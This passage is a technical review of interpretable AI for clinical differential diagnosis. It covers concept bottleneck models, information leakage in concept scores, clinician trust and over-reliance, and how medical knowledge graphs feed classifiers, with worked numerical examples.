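# Interpretable AI for differential diagnosis: do concept-based and graph-grounded classifiers make clinical decision support more trustworthy?

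## Differential diagnosis, decision support and what an explanation is for

A differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Doctors routinely work from such lists, mostly in their heads, and some of the earliest medical AI programs generated them. The most accurate of these programs now use models whose inner computations nobody can read. Researchers in interpretable AI for diagnosis try to build classifiers whose reasons a clinician can inspect. Some of these classifiers predict named clinical findings, or concepts, and compute the diagnosis from those. Others tie the diagnosis to a knowledge graph, a network of medical entities and the relations between them. The question is whether either design makes a system more trustworthy, meaning that its users can rely on it when it is right and catch its errors.

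Suppose a man shows his doctor an itchy, red, scaly patch on the forearm. Eczema, psoriasis and ringworm (a fungal infection of the skin) could all produce it. The doctor starts from how common each condition is among patients like this one, then looks for whatever would separate them. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. For a disease D and a finding F,

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skin patch must be either eczema or ringworm, and that eczema is three times as common. If a ring-shaped border appears in 60% of ringworm patches and 5% of eczema patches, seeing one multiplies the odds of ringworm by twelve, from 1:3 to 4:1. Ringworm moves to the top of the list, but one in five patients with this border would still have eczema, so the doctor scrapes off some scale and looks for fungus under a microscope.

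A differential diagnosis depends on the prior probability of each disease as well as on the findings. *An open access medical knowledge base* (Müller, Gangadharaiah et al., 2019) describes Doknosis, a prototype that ranks diseases from a list of symptoms. Given the symptoms of an Ebola patient, it returns different lists depending on whether the user selects only North America or includes Africa.

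Harder cases take many rounds of this. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, break the skill into choosing the most informative next question or test, weighing what a test might reveal against its cost and its burden on the patient, and recognising when the evidence is good enough to stop. *DxDirector* (2026) puts doctors' misdiagnosis rate in practice at close to 20%, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States.

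A decision support system gives the doctor a second list of possible diagnoses, drawn from far more diseases than one doctor keeps in mind. It is most likely to be used to widen the differential when a clinician is stuck, or to suggest a rare condition. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (2026), a guide for hospital doctors, recommends language models for both purposes, but advises physicians to reason through the case themselves first so that they keep the skill.

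### From knowledge bases to learned classifiers

People wrote the early systems' medical knowledge by hand. Doknosis, a late example, lists the findings associated with each disease and gives each finding a weight: 1.0 if it is always present, 0.1 if it occurs in a tenth of patients, and −1 if it rules the disease out. The program then searches for the smallest set of diseases that accounts for the patient's findings. Anyone can open the entry for malaria and dispute a weight. On 117 published cases, Doknosis and the established program DXplain each ranked the correct diagnosis first 33% of the time. Doknosis included it in its top twenty 65% of the time, and DXplain 62%.

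Müller and colleagues write that the first such systems "failed to find wide acceptance". They did not study why, but several problems they describe would have deterred a busy doctor. A readable knowledge base is little help to a doctor working through a case step by step if the program acts as a "greek oracle", giving one answer with no explanation. Doknosis also sometimes failed to recognise "shortness of breath" because it required the term "dyspnea". Building and updating the entries took scarce specialists a great deal of time, and some knowledge bases were no longer maintained while others stayed proprietary. Over the following decades developers turned to machine learning, in which a program fits its own numerical weights to large collections of records or images. This removed much of the hand labour, but also the entries that a doctor could open and dispute.

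### How well opaque systems now diagnose

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced an October 2026 paper in *Science* on the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 80% on more typical emergency department cases, while the physicians scored 47%.

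MAI-DxO gathers information about a case step by step. It chooses what to ask and examine, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as it goes, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes. In the 2025 version, which Nori and colleagues describe in detail, a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a probability-ranked differential of three conditions, one picks the tests that best separate them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the others for consistency. A second language model holds the case file and reveals findings only on request. If the published case has no result for a test, this second model generates one consistent with the case. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because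 treatment would stay largely the same.

When OpenAI's o3 simulated a panel of doctors debating in plain English, most of the diagnostic skill came from the model itself. With a minimal prompt and no panel, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases at an average cost of $7,850 in tests and visits. With the panel, it solved 79.9% at $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184. Across models from several companies, the panel added 11 percentage points on average, so weaker models gained more from it. The written debate makes the system look transparent, but the text cannot show whether it reflects what the model computed. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) warns that such output can be fluent and convincing even when the details of the case do not support it.

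An 83% score also leaves about fifty of the 304 cases wrong, and a physician who would solve barely a third of such cases alone would struggle to spot those errors without help. An accurate model also does not automatically make the doctor using it more accurate. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians working without specialist teams, and did not measure how physicians perform when they use the system. The company plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians working independently.

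### From patient data to the clinician's decision

For the man with the itchy forearm, the system starts with a photograph and a line of notes. A concept model turns these into named findings with a number for each, perhaps 0.9 for "scale" and 0.8 for "ring-shaped border". A knowledge graph, if the system has one, adds explicit relations, such as a link between ring-shaped borders and ringworm. The classifier uses the findings and any relations to compute a score for every disease, and the diseases ranked by score form the differential. The explanation shows part of this process, such as the findings that most affected the scores or a path through the graph. The clinician compares the differential and the explanation with the patient and decides on treatment.

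Few systems include all of these steps. Many concept models use no graph, and many graph-based systems take their findings directly from the text of the record. An error in one step can also affect the steps after it. If bad lighting produces a wrong score for "scale", the system can give the wrong diagnosis even if every later step works correctly.

Suppose the system ranks ringworm first and displays "scale" and "ring-shaped border" as its reasons. The explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model used to reach its output, so that removing the ring-shaped border would lower the ringworm score by about as much as the display implies. It would be unfaithful if most of the ringworm photographs in the training data came from one clinic and the model was responding to the colour cast of that clinic's camera. The explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a person. This one would convince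 most doctors whether or not it was faithful, because textbooks list scale and a ring-shaped border as signs of ringworm. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the display alone whether the explanation is faithful.

*Trust* is a state of the user. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) borrow a definition under which users trust a decision aid to the extent that they are "confident in, and willing to act on the basis of" its recommendations. A doctor who prescribes an antifungal cream because the system ranked ringworm first trusts the system in this sense, whether or not it deserves it. *Appropriate reliance* also depends on what the patient actually has. The doctor relies on the system appropriately if she follows it when the patient has ringworm and overrules it when he has eczema. Prescribing the antifungal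 for his eczema because of the system's ranking would be *over-reliance*.

Clinicians can therefore trust a system highly and still rely on it poorly, and the way they come to trust it makes this fairly likely. Schwartz and colleagues interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and physician assistants at two hospitals about a program that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate. Clinicians' trust grew when the prediction matched their own impression and shrank when it did not, although some treated the program as one data point among several and were less bothered by a mismatch. The sample is small, but the pattern is a problem for treating trust as the goal, because a system can correct clinicians only when it disagrees with them, which is also when they trust it less.

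### Interpretable models or validated ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for "inherently interpretable" models, and objects to the common practice of keeping a black box and explaining it afterwards. Later slides with the same title (Rudin, 2021) define a black box as a formula that is proprietary or too complicated to understand, and an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make its computations easier to follow. An explanation added to a black box is in effect a second, simpler model of it. If the two models agreed on every patient, the black box would be unnecessary. Because they do not, the explanation is wrong about some patients, and the user cannot tell which. An interpretable model needs no second model because its own explanations are, as Rudin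 put it in a talk (2020), "faithful to what the model actually computes".

Rudin's slides describe the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a proprietary program that rates the risk of reoffending. A typing error in the inputs to such a score can keep someone in prison years longer. A similar error in medicine would be a wrongly recorded finding, which a doctor could spot if the model showed what it had used. Rudin also argues that interpretable models do not seem to be less accurate for high-stakes decisions, and that understanding a model helps its builders find its faults and improve it.

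Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to win health workers' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as people in medicine hope explanations will. For example, a heat map over a chest X-ray marks the region that influenced the model, but not what in that region mattered. A radiologist who sees pneumonia there will naturally assume the model detected it too, so the reassurance comes from the radiologist's own reading. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on validation, which means rigorous testing on patients who were not in the training data, both from the hospital that supplied that data and from elsewhere. They do not want regulators to make explanations a condition of use. Explanations can still help to audit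 and monitor whole systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi.

Rudin and Ghassemi both reject after-the-fact explanations of a black box as a guide to the individual patient. Babic and colleagues (2021) do too in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, and they call what a user gets from such an explanation "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), however, revisits the criticisms and defends the field. Rudin and Ghassemi's disagreement is about the remedy.

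Each remedy has a gap. Validation gives an error rate over many patients, so a doctor may know that a system is wrong one time in six without knowing whether it is wrong about the current patient. Rudin's remedy works best when the inputs already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. When the input is a photograph, a model must first turn pixels into findings such as "scale". That model is usually a deep network, so part of the interpretable design is still a black box. The claim about accuracy also looks weaker for open-ended diagnosis than it did in 2018. MAI-DxO's score comes from a large language model, and a classifier with a fixed list of findings and diseases cannot attempt many of the same cases.

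An interpretable system can be less accurate than an opaque one and still lead to more correct diagnoses, because the clinician makes the final decision. Suppose an opaque system is right about 90 patients in 100 and clinicians accept everything it suggests, so 90 patients get the right diagnosis. If an interpretable system were right about only 84, but clinicians corrected half of its 16 errors and kept all its correct answers, 92 patients would get the right diagnosis. If its explanations were so persuasive that clinicians corrected only two errors, the total would be 86. If they corrected eight errors but also overruled eight correct answers, it would be 84.

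## How a concept layer turns findings into a diagnosis

Clinicians can correct a system's errors only if the system exposes something they can check. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers that expose named findings. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. An encoder g turns the input x, such as a photograph, into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x), one per finding. A predictor f then computes the diagnosis from these scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ), without access to the photograph. The encoder is usually still a black box, but the predictor can be as simple as a weighted sum.

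Suppose a doctor photographs a dark spot through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for examining skin, and wants to know whether it is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model uses three concepts, and the numbers here are invented. An atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines) has weight 1.5, a blue-white veil (a hazy patch over the spot) has weight 2.0, and regular dots, which suggest a harmless mole, have weight −1.0. A constant of −1.5, the bias, keeps the probability low when no finding is present. The encoder scores the three concepts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so

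z = 1.5 × 0.9 + 2.0 × 0.2 − 1.0 × 0.1 − 1.5 = 0.15

P(melanoma) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) ≈ 0.54.

The network adds 1.35 to the total, the veil adds 0.40 and the dots subtract 0.10. If the doctor looks again and sees an obvious veil that the encoder missed, she can set its score to 1, which is called an intervention. The model then recomputes z as 1.75, and the probability rises to about 0.85. If she sees no veil and sets the score to 0, the probability drops to about 0.44. The diagnosis therefore depends on the veil, and the display shows her which finding is worth a second look.

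An intervention changes a number inside the model and does not show cause and effect in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which may be a good sign of arthritis. Correcting the swelling score can therefore improve the prediction, even though swelling does not cause arthritis.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires images for which experts have recorded both the diagnosis y and the true concepts c. In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the recorded concepts from the images, and the predictor separately learns to predict the diagnosis from the recorded concepts. *Sequential* training fits the encoder in the same way but then fits the predictor to the encoder's scores, so that it can adapt to the encoder's mistakes. *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising

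Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ],

where i runs over the images and j over the concepts, L_Y penalises errors in the diagnosis, and L_C penalises errors in the concepts. The number λ sets how much a concept error costs relative to a diagnostic one. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary black box with a narrow layer in the middle.

Koh and colleagues tested joint, sequential and independent training on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.42 for joint and sequential training and 0.44 for both independent training and a standard network without concepts, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where the standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 20% and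 the other two 24%. The knee task is a favourable case because radiologists themselves use these ten findings to assign the grade.

Most of the error on the knee data arises in the encoder, the unreadable half of the model. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave the readable half, an independently trained predictor, the recorded values of all ten concepts, and its error was only 0.16. With the encoder's scores instead, its error was 0.44.

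That is also why interventions can help so much. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts with the recorded values, the error on the knee data fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were replaced, because its predictor had been trained on true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received correct concepts. These simulated interventions always supplied the recorded value, but a doctor will sometimes supply a wrong one.

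A bottleneck can also make a model rely less on irrelevant features of an image, like the clinic's camera in the ringworm example. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint model. Several species share each concept, so the model sees "black wing" against many backgrounds during training. They warn that this benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use.

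### Variants and what each gives up

A standard CBM needs experts to label every training image with every concept, and its accuracy suffers if the concept list leaves out something important. Researchers have developed several variants to avoid one or both problems.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace each single score with a list of numbers, or vector. From the image, the model computes one vector for the concept being present, ĉᵢ⁺, and one for its being absent, ĉᵢ⁻. It also computes a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and passes on a blend:

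ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

A doctor who sees a veil sets p̂ᵢ to 1, which replaces the blend with the "present" vector. The model receives random corrections like this during training so that it learns to respond to them. The vectors can encode much more than whether a veil is present, which helps accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. But the predictor uses the whole vector, while the doctor sees only p̂ᵢ.

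*Post-hoc* bottlenecks start from an existing network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) finds a direction in the network's internal representation for each concept, for example by comparing images that have the concept with images that lack it. The further an image's representation extends in that direction, the higher the concept's score. If nobody has labelled suitable images, a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space, can derive the direction from the concept's name (e.g. "blue-white veil").

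When the concept list is incomplete, the method adds a second predictor that works directly from the image representation. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains that this predictor learns the difference between the concept-based result and the correct answer. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) says it preserves accuracy "at the cost of reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck constraint". A doctor could delete the veil from the list of findings while the second predictor still used it in the diagnosis.

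*Label-free* bottlenecks don't use expert labels. Typically, a language model proposes the concepts, and a model like CLIP scores how well each image matches each concept's name. But without labels, developers cannot check whether the score for "blue-white veil" is high when there is a veil.

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024) replaced the predictor as well in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*. An image-and-text model scores the findings. A language model then receives a sentence listing those that scored above a threshold and chooses between melanoma and a harmless mole. A doctor can correct the findings by editing the sentence. On three skin datasets, the method's balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) was 8%, 1.5% and 5% higher than a standard CBM's.

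Those gains are for the better of two language models on each dataset, and they depend on an image-and-text model that its developers had already adapted to dermatoscope images. When Patrício and colleagues instead combined BiomedCLIP, a general medical model, with a trained linear predictor, the combination missed all 100 melanomas in one test set. The language model also replaces the readable half of the design, so a doctor can no longer look up how much a veil counts towards melanoma, and it may draw on knowledge that is not in the findings.

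### Requesting concepts one at a time

A doctor rarely checks every possible finding before making a diagnosis, and some concept models imitate this by requesting one concept at a time until they have enough. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these models choose concepts as if the encoder were always right. A model can then reach the correct diagnosis based on findings that the patient does not have.

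ReCAP allows the encoder to abstain. The encoder scores each concept several times with random parts of the network switched off, and if the scores vary too much it gives no answer. ReCAP then requests whichever concept it expects to separate the most pairs of cases with different diagnoses. If H stands for the answers so far, the amount still to separate is

R(H) = p(H)² × [1 − Σ_y p(y | H)²],

where p(H) is the probability that a case fits those answers. The part in brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen cases that fit the answers have different diagnoses. It is 0.5 when melanoma and a harmless mole are equally likely and 0.18 when melanoma has a probability of 90%. ReCAP stops once this number is low enough, then deletes any finding that it can remove without changing the diagnosis or noticeably shifting the probabilities.

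For one melanoma, ReCAP selected the veil, the regular dots and the atypical network, and the encoder predicted all three correctly. Three rival methods also diagnosed melanoma, but each used at least one wrong finding. Across five medical image datasets, 27.1% of the strongest rival's correct diagnoses used at least one wrong concept, compared with 9.6% of ReCAP's. For a standard CBM, judged on its most heavily weighted concepts, the figure was 46%. ReCAP was also slightly more accurate than the strongest rival (85.8% against 83.8%) and kept an average of two concepts per patient instead of nearly five.

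Much of the improvement comes from listing fewer findings, since each additional finding is another chance for error. In a simulation where the encoder was equally unreliable on every concept, all methods were about equally likely to include a wrong finding when they used the same number of concepts. Real encoders, however, are more reliable on some concepts than others. On blood cell images, over 90% of ReCAP's explanations contained no wrong findings at every length from two to ten concepts, while that share generally fell for the other methods as their lists grew.

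ReCAP keeps its list of findings short by deleting those that do not change its diagnosis, but a doctor may want to see them, particularly if they point to a different disease. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations with clinicians.

A wrong finding matters for appropriate reliance even when the diagnosis is right. A doctor who notices that the veil is not there has good reason to doubt the diagnosis and may overrule it, even though it is correct. If she does not notice, she may record a finding that the patient does not have.

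### How scores carry hidden information

A concept score can be right about the finding and still mislead if it also carries other information about the diagnosis, a problem called leakage. Suppose no patient in a group has a blue-white veil, but some have melanoma and the others have harmless moles. The encoder gives the veil a score of 0.3 in every melanoma and 0.1 in every mole. Both scores round to "absent", so the encoder's concept accuracy is perfect. If the predictor multiplies the veil score by 20 and subtracts 4, melanomas get z = 2, a melanoma probability of 0.88, and moles get z = −2, a probability of 0.12. The predictor therefore separates melanomas from moles using the veil score, although no patient has a veil.

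A doctor examines one of the melanomas, confirms that it has no veil, and sets the score to 0. That makes z = −4, and the probability of melanoma falls from 0.88 to 0.02. Her correction is accurate, but it removes the hidden signal and reverses a correct diagnosis.

Joint training encourages this, because the encoder can reduce the diagnostic error by adding information about the disease to its concept scores. Margeloiu and colleagues showed this on the knee X-rays by training models with only one concept. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80, while the joint model had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. The joint model's score must therefore have contained information about the grade beyond the value of the concept.

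Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that sequential training does not prevent leakage, even though the encoder learns the concepts without ever seeing a diagnosis. They trained an encoder to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A predictor then had to decide from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Because the true concepts were always "no", the predictor should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. It had learned to use variation in the scores, which reflect how far each image is from a boundary such as the one between "4" and "not 4".

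Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes these gradations. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on tasks where the concepts contained no information about the answer. Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, so a doubtful veil counts as much as an obvious one. And it cannot make up for a badly chosen list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues note that even rounded scores for meaningless, randomly defined concepts can capture a surprising amount about the images when there are enough concepts.

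### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing what a score reveals about the diagnosis with what the true finding reveals. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) ).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and I, the mutual information, is how much knowing the score or the true finding reduces that uncertainty. In the veil example, the leakage is 1, the maximum, because the score fully determines the diagnosis, while the true finding is the same for every patient and so provides no information about it. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, is how much better the learned scores predict one another than the true findings do.

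Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both were essentially perfect on the concepts and on the final task. When they replaced every concept score with its true value, one model stayed perfect and the other fell to about 33% accuracy. The models differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the one that stayed perfect and 0.01 for the other.

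Across eight datasets, higher concepts-task leakage correlated with worse performance after interventions, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest came from the only medical dataset, which covers skin lesions, so the measure predicts performance after interventions less well there than on the artificial tasks.

In the same experiments, setting λ too low increases leakage, as does letting the scores hold more detail than the findings require. Using a predictor that is too simple for the task also tends to increase it. A weighted sum, for example, is easy to read but cannot represent two findings that matter only in combination, so joint training encodes the combination in the scores. Choosing the most readable predictor can therefore make the scores less trustworthy.

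Missing concepts have a similar effect. When Parisini and colleagues removed 8 of the 18 skin findings, the accuracy achievable from the true findings fell from 99.9% to 84%. The model could then predict much more accurately by encoding information about the missing findings in its scores for the other 10. They also describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy findings, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

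Concept embeddings are especially prone to leakage. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, the models' accuracy rose with the amount of information about the final answer in the vectors, but was not clearly related to how well the models predicted the concepts. A doctor's intervention does not expose the leakage, because the "present" vector still comes from the image and keeps its hidden information. Some models also learned to make the vector for a concept's correct value more informative about the diagnosis than the vector for the wrong value, so an intervention improves the diagnosis partly by selecting the more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues conclude that concept embeddings may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

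They recommend testing the concept list before building a concept-based model, by training a classifier on the experts' recorded findings alone. If even a complex classifier cannot reach the required accuracy, the list is incomplete. If no further concepts are available, they would not use a concept-based model for that task.

### The case for keeping some leakage

That advice would rule out many real tasks, because a fixed list of findings seldom contains everything that separates one disease from another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list is incomplete. A model restricted to such a list will be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model, even if it is readable. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embeddings, objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable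 without defining a measure that could prove the claim wrong.

Leakage is "benign" in this account if it meets two conditions. The extra information must supply what the named concepts lack, and it must stay separate from the part of the model that an intervention changes. The veil example fails the second condition, since the hidden signal sits in the very number that the doctor overwrites. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

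L_int = average of L_Y( f( g(x | C := c) ), y ).

The notation C := c means that every named concept takes its true value before the model predicts. The model therefore learns to diagnose from corrected concepts, and the unnamed part helps most when it adds information those concepts leave out.

The main test used bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed numbers in addition to the 22 concept scores and identified 73% of the birds correctly. A leak-free model with the same 22 concepts identified 48%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model still improved when it received correct concept values. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. Without the extra loss term, they shared 2.0.

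This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions, but weaker evidence that the explanation is adequate. The overlap shows that the leaky model gives its most important named concepts a similar role, but not how much the 500 unnamed numbers contribute in total. The gap in accuracy means that for at least a quarter of the birds, the leaky model was right where the leak-free one was wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts also gives only a partial explanation, and is wrong more often.

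A doctor would find it harder to judge when to overrule a leaky model. If a leak-free model diagnoses melanoma on weak findings, she can see that they are weak and overrule it. With a leaky model, the unnamed numbers behind the same diagnosis may reflect a real sign of cancer that is missing from the list of findings, or just the colour cast of a clinic's camera. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but treats them as a general problem of deep networks and does not try to address it.

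When the predictor is a weighted sum, developers could at least show the doctor how much of the total came from the unnamed numbers. If those numbers contributed 1.6 of a melanoma total of 1.75, she would know that the findings on her screen explain very little of the diagnosis.

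## How a medical knowledge graph enters a classifier

A knowledge graph can supply a classifier with textbook facts that a concept bottleneck model has to learn from labelled images, such as that a ring-shaped border suggests ringworm. The graph stores each fact as a triple of two entities and a relation, such as (ringworm, has finding, ring-shaped border). The entities are the graph's nodes and the relations are its edges. Supplying facts this way should help most with diseases that have few labelled patients. A doctor can also read an edge and dispute it, as she can with an entry in Doknosis, but she cannot tell from the graph how the classifier uses it.

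### Where the edges come from

Most medical graphs build on vocabularies that specialist organisations maintain. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, assigns a single identifier to different names for the same thing, so "fever", "high temperature" and "burning up" all lead to one node. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) has over 12,000 standard terms for patients' abnormalities and links them to rare diseases, as Fei, Ding and colleagues describe in *Application of knowledge graphs in rare disease research* (2026). SNOMED CT covers diseases, drugs, laboratory tests and procedures. These vocabularies make it possible to match the words or codes in a patient's record to nodes, a step called entity linking.

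A vocabulary may not specify which findings belong to which disease. *DKEC* (Ge, Satpathy and colleagues, 2023) does not take its edges from UMLS because the UMLS interface does not directly link diseases to symptoms or treatments. Entity linking also leaves gaps. *KerPrint* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used SNOMED CT to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit, but many codes in the records matched nothing in the graph, so the model had to learn about them from the other codes at the same visit.

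Researchers also merge existing databases into larger graphs. One of the most widely used is PrimeKG, which *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (2023) introduced. It has 129,375 nodes and about four million edges from 20 public sources, according to *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*. *Comic* reports that its makers consolidated 22,236 disease terms into 17,080 diseases. Merging two terms means judging that they name the same disease, and a wrong judgement would mix the findings of two diseases in a single node.

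A program can also learn the edges from health records. Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, used 273,174 visits to a Boston emergency department to link 156 diseases to 491 symptoms. Their best method, called noisy OR, treats each disease as a possible cause of each symptom:

P(xᵢ = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − lᵢ) × Πⱼ fᵢⱼ^(yⱼ).

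Here xᵢ is 1 if the patient has symptom i, and yⱼ is 1 if the patient has disease j. The number fᵢⱼ is the probability that disease j fails to cause symptom i, and lᵢ is the probability that symptom i appears without any of the diseases. In an invented example, if flu fails to cause a fever 20% of the time and 5% of patients have a fever for some other reason, a patient with flu has a fever with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81. The strength of an edge is 1 − fᵢⱼ. For appendicitis, the strongest edges led to pain (0.88), nausea (0.40) and abdominal pain (0.36).

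85% of the program's suggestions were correct at a setting that recovered 60% of the edges physicians accepted. This figure is generous because a symptom that "rarely happens" counted as correct. One physician rated all the suggestions, and a second rated those for 15 diseases.

The errors came from both the statistics and the text. Two simpler methods linked shingles to bone loss, probably because both are common in old age. Noisy OR partly avoids this by fitting all the diseases together. The program searched for exact phrases, so it missed the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which staff had written as "bullseye", "bull eye" and several other ways. The graph also reflects where the records came from. Multiple sclerosis appeared often in the emergency department, although a graph Google built for the general public lists it as rare.

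The cheapest graph comes from the classifier's own training labels. Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *GRAPE*, give the edge between findings k and k′ the weight

A(k, k′) = P(k | k′) = (images with both findings) / (images with k′).

Suppose 100 chest X-rays show an enlarged heart, 400 show fluid around the lungs, and 40 show both. The weight between the two findings is 0.4 (40/100) in one direction and 0.1 (40/400) in the other. A graph built from these counts contains no outside medical knowledge, so it will link two findings even if they appear together only because of how one hospital selected its patients.

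### How message passing works

A graph neural network updates the numbers at each node using the numbers at its neighbours, a process called message passing. In the simplest version, a node v takes the average of its neighbours:

h′(v) = (1 / |N(v)|) × Σ h(u), summed over the neighbours u in N(v).

In real systems h is a long vector, but this example uses a single number. A patient has a fever (0.9), a cough (0.8) and no rash (0.0). If edges join "pneumonia" to fever and cough, its new value is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A false edge to rash would lower this to (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.0) / 3 ≈ 0.57, and pneumonia might drop below another disease in the differential. No one could tell from this patient's findings that the edge is false, because if pneumonia did cause a rash, the absence of one would count against pneumonia and the lower value would be reasonable.

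Most networks also keep some of the node's own information and multiply everything by learned weights:

h′(v) = σ( W_self h(v) + W_neigh × average of h(u) ),

where σ is a simple non-linear function. A second round brings in information from two steps away. Pneumonia then also receives information from other diseases that cause fever, since their values reached the fever node in the first round.

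Graph attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The network first computes a score for each edge, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

e(v, u) = LeakyReLU( aᵀ [ W h(v) ‖ W h(u) ] )

α(v, u) = exp( e(v, u) ) / Σⱼ exp( e(v, j) ), with j running over the neighbours of v

h′(v) = σ( Σ α(v, u) W h(u) ), summed over the neighbours u.

The symbol ‖ joins two vectors end to end, LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers, and the network learns W and a during training. Suppose the network scores the edges to fever and cough at 2 and the false edge to rash at −1. The attention weights are then 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and pneumonia's value is 0.83 (leaving out W and σ), close to the correct 0.85. Three equal scores would give 0.57 again.

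Attention can therefore limit the effect of a false edge, but only if training gives that edge a low weight. It can also account for the timing of events in a patient's history. Yang and colleagues include the time between two events, so the link between diabetes and heart failure can count for less when they occur three years apart. Developers often present attention weights as explanations, but researchers dispute whether the weights show what a model used.

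### Using a graph to read a clinical note

A classifier that reads notes has to find the few relevant words in a long text, and those words differ by diagnosis. *DKEC* uses a graph to identify which words matter for each diagnosis. Ge and colleagues tested it on 4,417 ambulance reports, with 43 treatment protocols as the labels, and on a public set of hospital records with 3,737 diagnosis codes.

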